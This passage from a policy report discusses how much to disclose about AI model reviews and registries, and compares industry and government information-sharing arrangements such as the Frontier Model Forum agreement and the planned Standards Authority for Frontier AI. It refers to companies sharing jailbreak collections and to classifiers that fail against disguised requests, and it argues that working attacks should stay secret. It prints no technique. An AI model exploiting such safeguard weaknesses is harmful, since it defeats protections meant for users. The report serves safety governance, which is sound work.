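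The middle level won't stay secret for long. If each of 50 operators has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Once A has fixed the problem, that level can include the fact that a classifier fails against requests in a certain disguise, but it shouldn't include the disguise itself.

The case for secrecy is stronger for working attacks than for the criteria used to judge a model. De Mooy objects to the federal government's unpublished review criteria because neither developers nor the public can tell whether officials apply them fairly. Under export controls, by contrast, the government has long published the threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would let the government classify technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long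 it lasted or how it ended.

The same division suits a registry. The public level should define each risk label, because readers can't interpret "High" without a definition. It should also list any suspension and name whoever ordered it, even if the reason stays at the government level. Developers can tune their models to pass published criteria, which is a good reason to keep the test questions secret but not to hide what the test measures.

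### What companies and governments have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the most developed arrangement. Its six participants, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share three kinds of information: flaws such as ways around a safeguard, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The material members have exchanged includes collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

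A suspension or a new access rule fits none of the three categories unless it reveals a flaw. The agreement also says recipients may use the information for only nine purposes, such as improving safeguards and evaluations, and choosing which supplier's model an agent should call is not one of them.

The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at its member firms, but gives no numbers. Its full agreement isn't public, so a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't find out whether or how the Forum enforces it. Members share readily when they have a common commercial interest. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train imitations on their models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in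 China*.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that a body with a mostly independent board review AI models before release. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the review to sell in the United States. He expected companies to join partly for the prestige of having a model that counts as "frontier". Tom Wheeler, a former telecoms regulator quoted by TechCentral, is sceptical and argues that comparable international bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

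OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Hassabis had wanted government backing, but the companies went ahead without it after a draft executive order stalled. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its plans include supporting outside testing, setting rules for reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its membership is unsettled (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). In early December, the launch was still unconfirmed.

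Two wider pledges date from the same autumn. Companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These milestones don't cover what the companies tell each other. The "Paris call", which six governments and ten AI companies had backed by November, goes further by committing signatories to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to give early warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

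On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a separate arrangement with China for an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel gives neither government a reason to share information about a model that is running normally.

| Arrangement | What it carries or would carry | Who receives it | Deployment status included? |
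|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing standards, incident-reporting rules, auditor certification | Not settled | Not in the reported plans |
| White House accord | Commitments on audits and internal controls | Not specified in the December milestones | Not in the December milestones |
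| Paris call | Capabilities, limitations, risks, early warnings | Not specified in detail | Perhaps, if a suspension prompts a warning |
| US–China channel | AI incidents | The two governments | Not as announced |
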